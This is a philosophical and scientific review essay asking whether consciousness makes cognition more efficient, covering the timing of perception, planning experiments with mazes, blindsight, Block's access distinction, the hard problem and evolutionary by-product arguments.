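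The longest delay comes from a 2019 experiment by Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog. They showed people a moving stream of paired short vertical bars, one above the other. In the first pair, one bar was slightly to the left or right of the other. People saw this shift in the whole stream and correctly reported its direction 75% of the time. But if a later pair had the opposite shift, the two cancelled out, and people could only guess. This happened even when the second shift came up to 450 milliseconds after the first. Fleming and Michel conclude that people don't generally experience a stimulus until at least 350 milliseconds after it appears, though they accept that the delay varies.

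People can act much faster than that. They can begin to move their eyes towards a picture of an animal in under 150 milliseconds. A baseball thrown at 100 miles per hour reaches the batter in about 375 milliseconds, so if his experience lags by 350 milliseconds, he doesn't experience the throw until the ball has almost reached him. Batters don't notice this delay. Fleming and Michel explain this by distinguishing the time an experience occurs from the time it represents. The batter's experience can represent the ball as meeting the bat as he swings, even if he has that experience 350 milliseconds later.

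Fleming and Michel conclude that unconscious vision guides fast actions and conscious vision is for planning. Planning takes time, and an animal has more time if it can see danger from further away. Fleming and Michel think conscious vision evolved when vertebrates moved from water onto land and could see roughly 100 times further. They cite computer simulations by Ugurcan Mugan and Malcolm MacIver in which prey that planned survived more often than prey that relied on habit. The advantage was greatest in places with moderate cover.

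#### Could experience be quick but incomplete?

Phillips objects that a stimulus need not become conscious at one particular moment. For instance, people detect movement before they can identify what moved. He suggests that people experience a stimulus quickly but incompletely, and that the experience changes as more information arrives. The second shift in the stream of bars could then alter an experience that had already begun.

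Fleming and Michel had anticipated a similar objection, that people experience the first shift but lose the information before they can report it. They call this ad hoc, because someone could say the same about any masked stimulus, and researchers usually accept that people don't see those. They also cite a 1995 experiment by Cowan and Greenspahn. A target appeared on the left and then, 100 milliseconds later, on the right, so it seemed to move across the screen. People had to press a key when it passed the middle or, in another condition, when it reached the end. If they first experienced the target on the right and only then the movement, they should have responded sooner to the end than to the middle, but they took equally long in both conditions.

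Phillips answers that people may detect movement at the same time as they detect the second target, before they experience the movement in any particular place. If so, they could respond equally quickly in both conditions. He also cites experiments by Joel Lachter and Frank Durgin in which people detected a masked target better when they answered quickly than when they answered slowly. This suggests that information about the target was briefly available and then lost. Fleming and Michel could attribute the quick answers to unconscious perception, but the dispute is about whether quick responses are unconscious.

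A cue that comes after a masked word has gone can also make people aware of the word, according to *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word after its sensory trace*. Fleming and Michel think the cue helps determine whether the person experiences the word at all. Phillips thinks late cues strengthen a fading memory instead.

Arstila and Railo (2026), in *Too slow to see?*, object that Fleming and Michel rely on rare effects. They estimate that conscious perception can emerge at around 200 milliseconds and guide behaviour. An earlier experiment supports this estimate. Railo, Revonsuo and Koivisto (2015), in *Behavioral and electrophysiological evidence for fast emergence of visual consciousness*, asked people to respond as soon as they consciously saw a target and to do nothing otherwise. People responded in just over 200 milliseconds. That time includes moving the hand, so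 if the experience triggered the response, it must have begun even earlier.

The experiment doesn't rule out an unconscious trigger. A signal strong enough to start the hand moving might usually become conscious a moment later, in which case people would respond on almost exactly the trials where they saw the target.

If the batter experiences the ball after 200 milliseconds, he has 175 left before it arrives, which may be enough to adjust his swing, but if he experiences it after 350, he has 25, which is too few. On either estimate, the experience comes too late for the fastest eye movements.

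Turner, Hogendoorn and Gwilliams, in *On the speed of conscious perception*, think the question is still open. Postdictive effects show how long the brain keeps combining information, but not when experience begins. Two brains could process the same signals and produce the same behaviour, yet differ in which of those signals the person experiences. They suggest that recordings of brain activity may therefore help more than behaviour. For example, the brain seems to take about 450 milliseconds to commit to hearing a "b" or a "p", which favours a slow account of speech perception, but people can repeat random syllables within about 200 milliseconds. De Jong, in *Conscious vision*, finds Fleming and Michel's evolutionary argument convincing but thinks they treat experience too much like a series of separate snapshots.

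In their response to the commentaries, Fleming and Michel still connect postdictive effects with experience and planning. They maintain that how far an animal can see strongly constrains theories of consciousness.

Even if conscious vision lags by a third of a second, the delay is a serious disadvantage only when an animal has to act at once. Browning and Veit (2026), in *Evolution, time, and the observer*, accept that conscious vision is too slow for escaping an ambush. But animals also have to find shelter, deal with each other and decide when to move to a new feeding place. A third of a second makes little difference to these, and a good choice of feeding place could save hours.

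### How much fits into consciousness?

Conscious processing also seems to have a small capacity. *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception* describes two well-known signs of this. People who concentrate on one task often fail to notice something unexpected in plain view, and people can miss large changes in a scene they are looking at.

But it is unclear whether the limit applies to experience or to access. In 1960 George Sperling briefly showed people 12 letters in three rows of four. They could name only about four. When a tone just after the letters disappeared signaled which row to report, they could name about three of its four letters. They didn't know in advance which row it would be, so they must have briefly retained about nine letters. Some researchers infer that people experience nearly all the letters and lose most of them before they can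 report them. Others think that people experience only a few letters in detail, and that the rest remain unconscious until the tone directs attention to them.

Only a few items become available for reasoning and report, and they seem to do so one after another. Jean-Rémi King and Valentin Wyart showed people a rapid series of pictures and could still detect each picture in the viewers' brain activity up to a second after it appeared. The brain was therefore processing several pictures at once, although people watching such a series presumably experience one picture at a time.

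Conscious processing takes up a lot of attention because its capacity is small. Someone who uses it to work out a route has less attention left for a conversation, whereas a practised skill leaves most of her attention free.

Kanai, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness*, suggest that selecting only a few events can also be useful. The brain can't have a ready-made circuit for every pair of events and every delay, so to link events separated by a gap, as in trace conditioning, it has to select a few to remember. Suppose 20 things happen shortly before an animal finds food. If it remembers only three of them, it has three possible signals to test instead of 20. This could save many learning trials, as long as the right signal is among the three.

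Selecting the three events is what saves trials, and an unconscious process that selected the same events would save just as many. Kanai and colleagues define the functions of consciousness as those that require a person to be awake and able to report a stimulus with confidence, so their proposal is mainly about access.

### What does it cost to be conscious?

Researchers know more about how much energy being awake takes than about how much any particular conscious process takes. In 1990 Pierre Maquet and colleagues found that the brain used about 44% less glucose in deep sleep than in waking. In REM sleep, when people often have vivid dreams, it used about as much as in waking. In 1995 Michael Alkire and colleagues found that the brain used about 55% less glucose under the anesthetic propofol. In 2016 Johan Stender and colleagues found that in patients with brain injuries who showed signs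 of awareness, or soon regained it, the cortex generally used at least 42% of the normal amount.

These measurements suggest that a conscious brain uses a lot of energy, but they don't isolate how much of that energy goes to experience. Deep sleep and anaesthesia also reduce much unconscious processing, including some speech processing. A brain that uses very little energy may be unable to do much of anything.

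We can learn even less from the figures about single processes. Marcus Raichle estimated in 2006 that responding to the momentary demands of the environment may take as little as 0.5% to 1% of the brain's energy. An adult brain uses roughly 20 watts, so all of a person's responses together may take as little as 0.1 to 0.2 watts. The difference between doing one small part of this consciously and doing it unconsciously must be tiny compared with the difference between waking and deep sleep.

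Visible words activate more of the brain than masked words do, which probably takes more energy. But visible words are also stronger stimuli, and people can do more with them, so the brain isn't doing the same job in both cases. Lau and Passingham's experiment allows a fairer comparison, because people identified shapes equally well under two kinds of masking. In the condition where people more often reported seeing the shapes, brain scans showed more activity in part of the prefrontal cortex. This may mean that conscious processing takes more energy, but the scans measured changes in blood oxygen in particular regions, not the whole brain's energy use.

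### What planning can save

Planning is the best case for a gain in efficiency, because it uses some time and attention now to avoid mistakes later. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and researchers then make that food unpleasant to it. A rat that acts from habit may keep pressing, because pressing used to bring a reward. A rat that plans can work out that the lever leads to food it no longer wants, and stop without another trial. Psychologists call this "model-based" planning because it requires a model of the world, meaning some knowledge of which actions lead to which results.

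Several findings suggest that people need to perceive something consciously before they can use it this flexibly. In one type of experiment, people are shown the word "referee" and asked to complete "ref…" with any *other* word. They can do this if they consciously saw "referee", but if it was masked, they write "referee" more often than chance. GY made similar mistakes about his blind field, and made them more often when the stimulus had higher contrast, so a weak signal alone doesn't explain them.

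Kanai and colleagues add that D.F., who could post a card through a slot, got the angle wrong when researchers turned off the light and made her wait a few seconds before reaching. Her unconscious control of movement seems to depend on current visual input, so it would be of little use for a plan she carried out later. But the pathway that guides her hand may hold information only briefly, and that would limit it whether or not its contents were conscious.

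#### Is the planning itself conscious?

Fleming and Michel think that people consciously perceive the scene but unconsciously simulate what might happen next. They cite recordings from rodents in which cells in the hippocampus alternated between representing two possible paths through a maze, spending about 125 milliseconds on each. They argue that if people experienced simulations this rapid, the simulations would constantly compete with perception. They add that the brain has to distinguish imagined scenes from the real one, a process called reality monitoring, which they connect with experience.

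Krakauer and Quilty-Dunn, in *Perceptual consciousness probably did not evolve for model-based planning*, reply that unconscious model-based planning probably does not exist. Conscious perception must then serve either conscious planning or some other function, and they favour the second option. Herzog and Doerig, in *Silver bullets and sensory horizons*, make almost the opposite objection. They think that planning and reality monitoring can both work without consciousness, so Fleming and Michel's account may make consciousness an epiphenomenon. The rodent recordings don't resolve this disagreement, because nobody knows whether the animals experienced the paths.

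### Planning with a simpler map

A good way to save effort in planning is to leave things out. Someone who crosses a living room to reach the door may need to think about the coffee table but not the bookcase. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, developed a model of which things a person should leave out. They call it value-guided construal, where a "construal" is a simplified version of the task. The value of a construal is

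VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c).

Here c is the construal, the set of things the person takes into account, and VOR(c) is its "value of representation". The plan π_c is the best one she could make if only the things in c mattered. U(π_c) is how well that plan would work in the real task, where the things she left out can still get in her way. C(c) is the mental effort the construal takes, which Ho and colleagues measure by the number of things in it.

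In their first experiment, people moved a dot through mazes with seven obstacles each. A construal can include or leave out each obstacle, so there are

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 128

possible construals of one maze, from an empty one to one with all seven obstacles. Suppose that obstacle A blocks the direct route to the goal, obstacle B blocks the obvious way round A, and the other five are out of the way. If each move costs one point, the values might look like this:

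| Obstacles in the construal | Moves in the real maze | U(π_c) | C(c) | VOR(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | −22 | 0 | −22 |
| A only | 18 | −18 | 1 | −19 |
| A and B | 12 | −12 | 2 | −14 |
| All seven | 12 | −12 | 7 | −19 |

The construal with A and B is the best of the 128. Including the other five obstacles would make the plan more complicated without shortening the route.

The formula leaves out the computation needed to find the best construal. Someone who compared all 128 construals would have to make 128 plans just to ignore five obstacles, which would be very inefficient. Ho and colleagues don't try to explain how people find a good construal. Da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, agree that people can't be doing the full calculation. They describe a newer "just in time" model in which people build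 up a construal as they imagine possible paths. In the example, a person might imagine going straight to the goal, run into A, imagine going round it, run into B, and then find a clear route. She would have imagined three routes instead of making 128 plans.

#### Which obstacles were people aware of?

After each maze, Ho and colleagues asked people how aware they had been of each obstacle. People generally gave higher ratings to the obstacles that the model predicted they would include when planning. In another experiment, 78 people chose which of two obstacles had been in the maze. Some mazes had an obstacle that mattered for planning but was far from the best route. The model predicted people's memory in these mazes too, so people were not just remembering the obstacles they had passed.

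Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues reanalysed the ratings from two of Ho's experiments, with 161 and 162 people, and tested another 35 people in a laboratory. These 35 saw each maze, now with six obstacles, for six seconds while keeping their eyes on its centre. The obstacles then disappeared, and one second later the participants had to move the dot to the goal from memory.

In all three groups, the ratings varied with an obstacle's position as well as its relevance. If people were aware of an obstacle, they tended to be aware of its nearest neighbours too, and less aware of the most distant obstacles. The ratings were closer to Ho's predictions when the relevant obstacles were all on one side of the maze. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues explain both results by comparing attention to a spotlight, which can't easily pick out a relevant obstacle without also lighting up an irrelevant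 one next to it.

They added this spotlight to the model by averaging each obstacle's predicted relevance with that of its neighbours within three squares. Suppose an obstacle has a 0.1 probability of being in the construal, and its two neighbours have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. The neighbours' average is 0.8, so the new prediction for the obstacle is

(0.1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.45.

The new model predicted the ratings better in all three groups, but among the 35 people in the laboratory it did so only for mazes with relevant obstacles on both sides.

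Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues also compared separate groups of people from Ho's experiments and found that obstacles with higher awareness ratings were remembered better, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would be a perfect match). The ratings were therefore probably not careless guesses. But people gave them after they had finished planning, so they may have judged their awareness partly by how well they remembered each obstacle.

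The evidence that better construals saved time is weaker. People solved 95% of the mazes in under 20 seconds with few wasted moves, so there was little room for improvement. They were faster when the relevant obstacles were on one side, but also on trials where their ratings were further from Ho's model, which is supposed to describe the most efficient construal. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues suggest that other influences on speed, such as where the relevant obstacles were, hid the benefit. That may be right, but their experiment doesn't show that people who followed the model planned more quickly.

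### Why settle on one scene?

Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues also argue that planning should start from conscious representations. In the early stages of perception, which most researchers think are unconscious, the brain can represent several possibilities at once, such as a range of angles for a line. Someone who experiences the line usually sees it at one angle. If she had to plan for every possibility, she would soon have too many plans to manage.

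Suppose that five things about a scene are unclear, such as whether a gate is open and whether a dog is loose. If each has two possible answers, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible scenes. If the person then has three options at each of six steps, each scene leads to 3⁶ = 729 possible paths, which makes

32 × 729 = 23,328

paths in all. If she settles on one scene before she plans, she has only 729 paths to consider.

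That is a large saving. If she could check one path every 125 milliseconds, as the rodents seemed to, 23,328 paths would take her nearly 49 minutes, and 729 would take about a minute and a half. A minute and a half is still too long, so she also has to simplify. If she could rule out one option at every step, only 2⁶ = 64 paths would remain, and she could check them in eight seconds.

Settling on one scene also carries a risk. If she is 90% sure of each of the five answers, and they are independent, the probability that she is right about all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so she would start from a partly mistaken scene about four times in ten. A mistake about something irrelevant does no harm, but missing that the dog is loose could be disastrous. She might do better to plan for the two or three likeliest scenes, or to look again before she decides.

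The argument explains why a planner would often benefit from a single scene, but not why the planner has to experience it. When D.F. turns the card to fit the slot, her brain has to settle on one angle for her hand, though she does not experience the slot's angle. The brain might also keep other possibilities in reserve while the person experiences only one, in which case planning would use more than the experienced scene.

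### Awareness, attention or simplification?

In Ho's formula, simplification accounts for all the work saved. The formula has no term for experience, and a computer program that left out the same five obstacles would save the same amount of work. Attention may be how people simplify, which would explain why they find simplifying harder when relevant and irrelevant obstacles are close together.

The experiments can't show what awareness adds, because da Silva Castanheira and colleagues inferred where people attended from what they said they were aware of. A person who attends to an obstacle will usually experience it, remember it and use it in her plan. All three could follow from attention, even if the experience contributes nothing to the plan.

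To separate them, researchers would have to hide an obstacle from people's awareness while they attended to its location, then see whether they planned a route around it. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues suggest adapting the mazes to test how unconsciously presented cues affect planning. If people avoided the hidden obstacle, that would show they can take it into account without being aware of it. A failure to avoid it would be harder to interpret, since hiding the obstacle might also weaken the signal too much for planning.

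### A verdict for each resource

Conscious processing is less efficient than unconscious processing when the brain already has a good routine for the task. It is more likely to be the more efficient way when a task is new and mistakes have serious consequences, though the evidence for this is much stronger for planning and access than for experience.

| Resource | For a single response | For a whole new task |
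|---|---|---|
| Time | Costly, by at least 120 milliseconds and perhaps by 350 or more | Probably cheap if a plan prevents long detours |
| Attention | Costly, because few items are available at once | Possibly cheap if the person selects the right items |
| Energy | Unknown, and probably a tiny difference | Unknown |
| Neural units | No direct measurements | Feedback can save units, but may do so without experience |
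| Learning trials | No saving if a habit already works | The best-supported saving, because a planner can change course without trial and error |

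## Would a gain in efficiency explain why some processes are conscious?

Planning can save an animal a lot of trial and error. Suppose psychologists went further and proved that people learn a new task in fewer trials when they plan consciously. They would have shown that conscious planning is efficient, but they might still not know why it is conscious. To explain that, an account has to pass four tests:

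1. Conscious processing must save a stated resource, compared with unconscious processing that does the same job.
2. The saving must come from consciousness and not from something that accompanies it, such as attention.
3. The account must predict which processes are conscious.
4. The account must say why the saving involves experience.

An account can easily pass one of these tests and fail the others. A heart that pumps harder moves more blood and makes more noise, but the noise doesn't move the blood. Someone who knew only that the two go together could think it does.

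### The thirsty patient

Anthony Marcel observed in 1986 that a thirsty blindsight patient would not reach for a glass of water on his blind side. (The example is idealised, since these patients can't make out shapes well enough to identify a glass.) Several philosophers and psychologists concluded that experience must be what lets people use information in voluntary action. Baars similarly argued for 18 functions of consciousness, on the grounds that people lose them under masking, distraction or anaesthesia.

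Block calls this type of argument a fallacy. The patient doesn't experience the glass, but he also has no access to information about it. The lack of access is enough to explain why he doesn't reach for the glass, because the information never gets to the systems that reason and control action. The case therefore gives no reason to think that experience would have contributed anything. The patient may still lack access because he lacks experience. Block calls that a bold hypothesis rather than a fallacy, but it needs its own evidence.

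The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield described patients who had epileptic seizures while walking, driving or playing the piano. They carried on mechanically but could not make new decisions. The philosopher John Searle took them to be totally unconscious, and concluded that consciousness makes behaviour more flexible and creative. Block objects that nobody had shown the patients' experiences had stopped. A patient who threads his way through a crowd presumably sees the people he avoids. He has clearly lost the ability to plan and decide, which is part of access consciousness. Searle also wrote that a driver totally unconscious of the road would crash, but one of the patients he took to be totally unconscious drove home.

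Robinson, Maley and Piccinini (2015) point out in *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?* that even if the patients did lose their experiences, the seizure could have separately disrupted their ability to make decisions. Block illustrates the general problem with a story about Martians who want to know what a drinking fountain in the Pentagon is for. When they vaporise it, the pipes burst noisily and everyone comes out to look, so the Martians conclude that the fountain's function was to keep people in their offices.

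Block does think the original argument gets something right. Experience and access seem almost always to occur together, and he followed up reports of patients resembling his imaginary superblindsighter but confirmed none of them. He compares three ways experience could relate to the "executive system", the part of the mind that reasons and controls action.

| Where experience arises | Does it help to control action? |
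|---|---|
| Before the executive system, as a gateway to it | Yes |
| Within the executive system | Yes, if experience is the same thing as the processing there, but not if it is a by-product |
| After the executive system | No |

Blindsight is consistent with all three options. Block's evidence against the middle option is that the solution to a hard problem can suddenly occur to someone. Some high-level reasoning must have produced the solution, but the person experienced none of the steps. This suggests that not all executive processing is conscious, but it does not show whether experience is a gateway or a by-product.

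### Could anyone study experience without function?

Block's argument assumes that experience and access could in principle occur without each other. Cohen and Dennett (2011), in *Consciousness cannot be separated from function*, reply that nobody could ever test a theory that separates them. They imagine a "perfect experiment" in which surgeons isolate the brain areas that process colour. These areas respond to a red apple exactly as before but no longer send signals to the rest of the brain.

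The patient recognises the apple by its shape and says that he sees no colour. If red used to make him tense, it no longer does, because that would be an effect on the rest of his brain. According to some theories, experience requires only the right activity within visual areas, which implies that he still experiences red but can't access the experience. Nothing he says or does could be evidence against this, so Cohen and Dennett conclude that such theories are outside science.

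Their view doesn't require a conscious person to act. Someone who was completely paralysed could still attend to what she heard and store it in memory, which is enough.

The perfect experiment shows that researchers could not confirm an experience cut off from all function, but not that no such experience exists. Block's objection to the argument from blindsight holds whether or not one exists, because he only needs experience and function to be different enough that evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other. But if Cohen and Dennett are right that consciousness consists of functions such as attention, working memory and decision-making, the second test is too demanding as it stands, because there would be no experience left over to make a separate contribution. Theorists should then ask which functions make up consciousness and whether those functions make cognition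 more efficient.

In *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) also want to recast the distinction between experience and access. They think this could unite theories that explain consciousness by sensory processing with those that explain it by cognition.

### Do certain functions make people conscious?

Kim and Chong (2026), in *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, suggest that the brain implicitly assesses how strong and reliable its own representations are, and that a person becomes conscious of something when the representation is reliable enough for certain functions. Researchers usually take the link between consciousness and good performance as a sign that consciousness enables people to do things, but on this view people may be conscious of things because they already have the information they need to perform well.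 For example, someone who can grasp and describe a cup she sees clearly may see it clearly because her brain already has information good enough for both tasks.

This would explain, without appealing to experience, why people do so much better with visible words than with masked ones. However, Kim and Chong think people rely on experience to decide whether to attempt something or gather more information first. A person who sees the cup only dimly may turn on the light before she reaches for it. That could prevent a failed attempt, although an unconscious estimate of reliability could presumably do the same.

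Kim and Chong also cast doubt on one of the fairest comparisons available, Lau and Passingham's experiment with two kinds of masking. The masks followed the shape after different intervals, and people may have noticed the difference. If so, their reports of seeing the shape reflected something irrelevant to identifying it, and the experiment did not compare the same information with and without experience. Nobody has yet found a way to vary experience alone, so no efficiency account has clearly passed the second test.

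### Why would a saving feel like anything?

Suppose someone showed that conscious planning saves trials because it is conscious. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1995) gives a reason to think that this would still not explain experience. He separates the "easy problems" of consciousness, such as how the brain combines information or directs attention, from the "hard problem". The easy problems may take a century or more of research, but scientists know that solving them means finding the mechanisms that perform these functions. The hard problem is why performing the functions comes with any experience.

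Chalmers contrasts explaining consciousness with explaining genes. Once biologists had explained how DNA stores and passes on hereditary information, it made no sense to ask why DNA is also a gene, because being a gene just means doing that job. But after a scientist has explained how a brain detects red, reports it and remembers it, it still makes sense to ask why seeing red feels like something.

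He applies the point to several theories. Synchronised firing might explain how the brain binds colour to shape, but not why anyone experiences a bound object. The global workspace might explain why information is widely available, but not why anyone experiences it. He makes the same complaint about Edelman's theory. He does not deny that experience may have a function, but he argues that explaining what it does would be different from explaining why it exists.

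Chalmers proposes that experience is a fundamental feature of the world, like mass, and that basic laws connect it to physical processes. If he is right, efficiency could at most explain why animals evolved the processes that these laws connect to experience, not why the laws hold.

Functionalists reject the question because they hold that a conscious state is simply a state with the right role in the mind. Dennett, in *Are we explaining consciousness yet?*, compares consciousness to fame. Once millions of people know who a singer is, nothing further has to happen to make her famous. Similarly, he thinks it is a mistake to look for consciousness as a further effect of global accessibility, because global accessibility is consciousness. *Function and Phenomenology* similarly objects that Chalmers starts by assuming that experience accompanies neural functions instead of being identical to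 them.

Physicalism falls between these positions. Block (2001), in *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*, explains that functionalists identify consciousness with a role, while physicalists identify it with the biological process that fills that role in us. For a physicalist, experience could do useful work in human brains, but a process that did the same work in another system might not be conscious.

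Functionalism offers the simplest link between efficiency and experience. If being conscious is being globally accessible, then any efficiency gain from global accessibility is a gain from consciousness. But evidence of that gain can't establish that the two are identical, because Chalmers, who denies that they are, would predict the same gain. A functionalist needs independent reasons for thinking that experience is nothing more than a functional role.

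### How the three accounts do

On the labelling account, shared detectors save neural units, but they would do so whether or not the animal experienced anything. Dessalles and Zalla's argument from vowels doesn't change this.

Dessalles and Zalla's account does better at predicting what is conscious. It implies that people experience the outputs of modules but not the steps inside them, which fits speech and vision well. It fits D.F. less well, because the pathway that guides her hand delivers an angle that she doesn't experience. They could answer that only one system uses that angle, so it needs no label. Whether an output is conscious would then depend largely on how many systems use it, which is close to workspace theory. They also don't say why a label has to feel like anything. Lau and Michel answer that being conscious of something consists of the brain's marking it as real, but this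 is an identity claim like Dennett's.

The integration account covers several theories with different savings. Feedback can save neural units, as in Albantakis's simulations, and a workspace could save connections. If 20 specialised systems each had a direct line to every other system, they would need

20 × 19 = 380

one-way connections. With one connection into a shared workspace and one out of it for each system, they would need only 40. The price is that the systems have to take turns. An airline saves routes in the same way when it sends passengers through a hub, so the saving comes from the layout of the network. It comes from experience only if experience consists of broadcasting.

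Integrated information theory similarly identifies consciousness with a kind of causal structure. The unfolding argument shows that a network without that structure could produce the same behaviour, though it would usually need more units.

Workspace theory makes the clearest predictions about which contents are conscious. Researchers can test these predictions, though some have failed. Under integrated information theory, by contrast, the system that parses speech could be slightly conscious on its own, and nobody can check whether it is.

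Of the proposed gains in efficiency, the planning account's reduction in learning trials has the best support. It is harder to attribute this gain to experience, because in the maze experiments people's awareness of an obstacle went along with their attention to it. The account also has trouble predicting which processes are conscious. People experience the taste of soup, a tune they are half listening to and a headache they can do nothing about, whether or not they are planning anything. Fleming and Michel can say that these experiences are available for planning. But they think the planning itself is mostly unconscious, so they have to explain why the perceived scene is conscious when the simulations that use it are not. They suggest that experience helps the brain distinguish the real scene from imagined ones, but this doesn't explain why the brain could not do so without experience.

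### Does experience do anything at all?

These difficulties have led some theorists to suspect that experience has little or no function. In *Is Human Information Processing Conscious?*, Velmans (1991) argues that consciousness nearly always results from focal attention but does not itself enter into information processing. On his account, many tasks seem to require consciousness because they require focal attention. When someone isn't conscious of a stimulus, she also hasn't fully attended to it, and the missing attention explains why she fails at the task.

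Velmans holds that conscious states have effects when described from the person's own perspective, and that this description complements the scientific one and can't be reduced to it, so he is not simply an epiphenomenalist. Block, in *Evidence against epiphenomenalism*, nevertheless treats him as one, and claims that the data in Velmans's own survey count against epiphenomenalism.

Rosenthal (2008) instead distinguishes the benefits of a mental state from the benefits of its being conscious. Perceiving, thinking and feeling emotions help an animal to survive. But on his theory, a mental state is conscious only if the person is aware of being in it, and a state can have most of its effects without that awareness. For example, someone's thirst can send her to the kitchen before she notices that she is thirsty. Any benefit of the thirst being conscious would have to come from her awareness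 of it, and he thinks that awareness adds little.

Newen and Montemayor (2025), in *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, argue that a person has to be aware of a strong desire as her own before she can start to inhibit it or weigh it against other desires. That would be a substantial benefit for someone trying to give up smoking. But this benefit comes from awareness of one's own mind, so it can't explain why an animal without such awareness would feel thirsty.

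In 2017 David Oakley and Peter Halligan compared conscious experience to a rainbow, which accompanies processes in the atmosphere without influencing them. They argued that unconscious systems produce all the contents of consciousness, including the feeling of being in control, and assemble them into a continuous personal narrative. They think that experiencing this narrative has no effect, but that the narrative itself is useful because people can share its contents and so predict each other's behaviour.

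In *Other Minds and the Origins of Consciousness*, the philosopher Ted Everett argues that the ability to perceive one's own mental states probably evolved as a by-product of the more useful ability to represent the minds of others.

#### By-products and accidents

Robinson and colleagues defend the general possibility that experience is a by-product or an accident of evolution. The blind spot in the human eye, for example, is a by-product. It has no use of its own and exists because the fibres of the optic nerve have to leave through a hole in the retina. An accident is a trait that spreads by chance, as some biologists believe blood types did.

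A by-product need not be an epiphenomenon. The brain's pinkish-grey colour reflects light, so it has physical effects, but natural selection did not favour brains for being that colour. Experience could likewise affect what people do without having helped them survive.

Even a harmful by-product can persist if it is tied closely enough to something useful. Robinson and colleagues imagine a species whose horns help it to survive but are bright white, which attracts predators. Selection will eventually remove the white if horns of another colour are possible, but if horns can only be white, the colour will last as long as the horns do more good than it does harm. So even if experience wasted energy, it could persist as an unavoidable result of having a complex brain.

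Robinson and colleagues propose that experience may arise in any system with enough tightly connected parts, or in any sufficiently powerful processor of information. Complex unconscious processing is evidence against this. The brain does an enormous amount of computation to parse a sentence or recognise a face, and nobody experiences that computation. If complexity alone produced experience, people should experience much more of what their brains do. A by-product theorist therefore needs to say which kind of complexity matters, and that account must be tested by its predictions, like any other theory.

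The argument that consciousness is a by-product also relies heavily on the failure to find a function for it. Robinson and colleagues accept that experience may turn out to contribute something, and present their view as an alternative worth exploring.

#### Evolutionary replies

The psychologist William James argued against the view that experience has no effects. Burns hurt, and food tastes good to a hungry person. If feelings had no effects, he reasoned, natural selection could not have matched pain to harm and pleasure to benefit, and burns might just as well have felt pleasant.

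An epiphenomenalist can answer that selection favoured the brain states that make animals avoid fire, and that these states happen to hurt. But then it seems a coincidence that these states produce an unpleasant feeling rather than a pleasant one. Functionalists don't face this problem, because they hold that part of what makes a feeling unpleasant is that it makes the animal avoid its cause. I think James's argument is a real difficulty for epiphenomenalism, but it doesn't show that feelings make avoidance more efficient.

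Nichols and Grantham (2000), in *Adaptive Complexity and Phenomenal Consciousness*, try to show that experience is an adaptation without naming its function. They point out that several systems have to cooperate to produce a unified experience of sight, sound and touch. Biologists treat the same sort of complexity in the eye as evidence that it is an adaptation. Robinson and colleagues reply that an unconscious system could do the unifying, and experience could be a by-product of the result. Ventriloquism makes this reply plausible, since the audience experiences the voice and the moving mouth only after their brains have combined the two.

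Fitch and colleagues reply to the idea of zombies, which behave exactly like people but experience nothing. If the painfulness of pain is necessary for learning to avoid the place where it happened, a zombie would go back to that place, and so would not behave like a person. More generally, if experience has any function that nothing else can perform, zombies are impossible. This is correct, but it gives no independent evidence that experience has such a function.

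In *The causal efficacy of consciousness*, Ukachoke (2026) gives the example of hot water spilling on someone's foot. Her leg jerks back and her heart rate starts to rise before the pain arises, so the pain can't have started these reactions and can affect only what comes later. Ukachoke argues that remembering the pain, comparing it with other pains and describing it require information about how it feels, so the pain must influence these processes by supplying that information.

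The last step is the weak point, because the brain activity that produces the pain might supply all the information that memory and speech need. An epiphenomenalist will say that it does. Even if Ukachoke is right, the clearest effects of experience would be on what people remember and say about their experiences, which is very different from making cognition more efficient.

Evolutionary arguments also need evidence about which animals are conscious, so that researchers can check whether experience appeared along with some ability. In *Consciousness at sea*, Mikhalevich (2025) calls the lack of an agreed way to collect this evidence the "measurement problem". She also warns against misconceptions that come from adaptationism, the tendency to explain traits too readily by natural selection.

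### A job that something else could do

Herzog and Doerig think that every function Fleming and Michel propose, including planning and bringing a decision to an end, could work without consciousness. A computer program, for example, can plan a route and, as far as anyone can tell, experiences nothing. Herzog and Doerig add that current theories generally place too much weight on a few explanatory factors.

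This is a good objection to the claim that consciousness is necessary for planning, but a poor one to the claim that it contributes to planning in animals that have it. Fish get oxygen through gills, but that doesn't mean lungs have no function. Robinson and colleagues make a similar comparison with DNA. There could perhaps be organisms that pass on their traits through some other molecule, but passing on traits is still a function of DNA in every organism on Earth.

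Block uses the example of a hydraulic computer, which calculates by moving water through pipes. An electronic computer could do the same calculations without water, but the hydraulic computer would fail if someone drained it. Experience might be like the water. If so, removing it from a human brain would stop the brain from working normally, even though a different kind of system could work without it.

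Natural selection works on the variants that actually exist in a population. Suppose that one animal in 1,000 has a mechanism that happens to involve experience, that offspring inherit it, and that animals with it leave 1% more offspring than the rest in each generation. The odds of finding the mechanism in a randomly chosen animal are then

odds after t generations = (1/999) × 1.01ᵗ.

About 13% of the animals have the mechanism after 500 generations, and about 95% have it after 1,000. It spreads because it is slightly better than what the other animals have. An unconscious mechanism that would have done the job equally well does not affect this if no animal has it.

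Efficiency accounts can use this defence more easily than accounts on which consciousness is necessary, because they already accept that unconscious processing could achieve the same results less efficiently. Robinson and colleagues generally assume that selection can't distinguish a conscious process from an unconscious one with the same outward effects, but they add in a footnote that if one of the two used more energy, selection would favour the other. Defenders still have to find such a difference, and nobody yet knows how much energy any particular conscious process uses.

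The defence also makes planning much weaker evidence of experience, because a bee or a robot that plans well might be using another mechanism that does the same job. Fitch's reply to the zombie argument no longer works either, since it requires a function that only experience can perform. The calculation would be the same for a mechanism that involved no experience, so it explains why a useful mechanism became and stayed common, but not why this mechanism involves experience.

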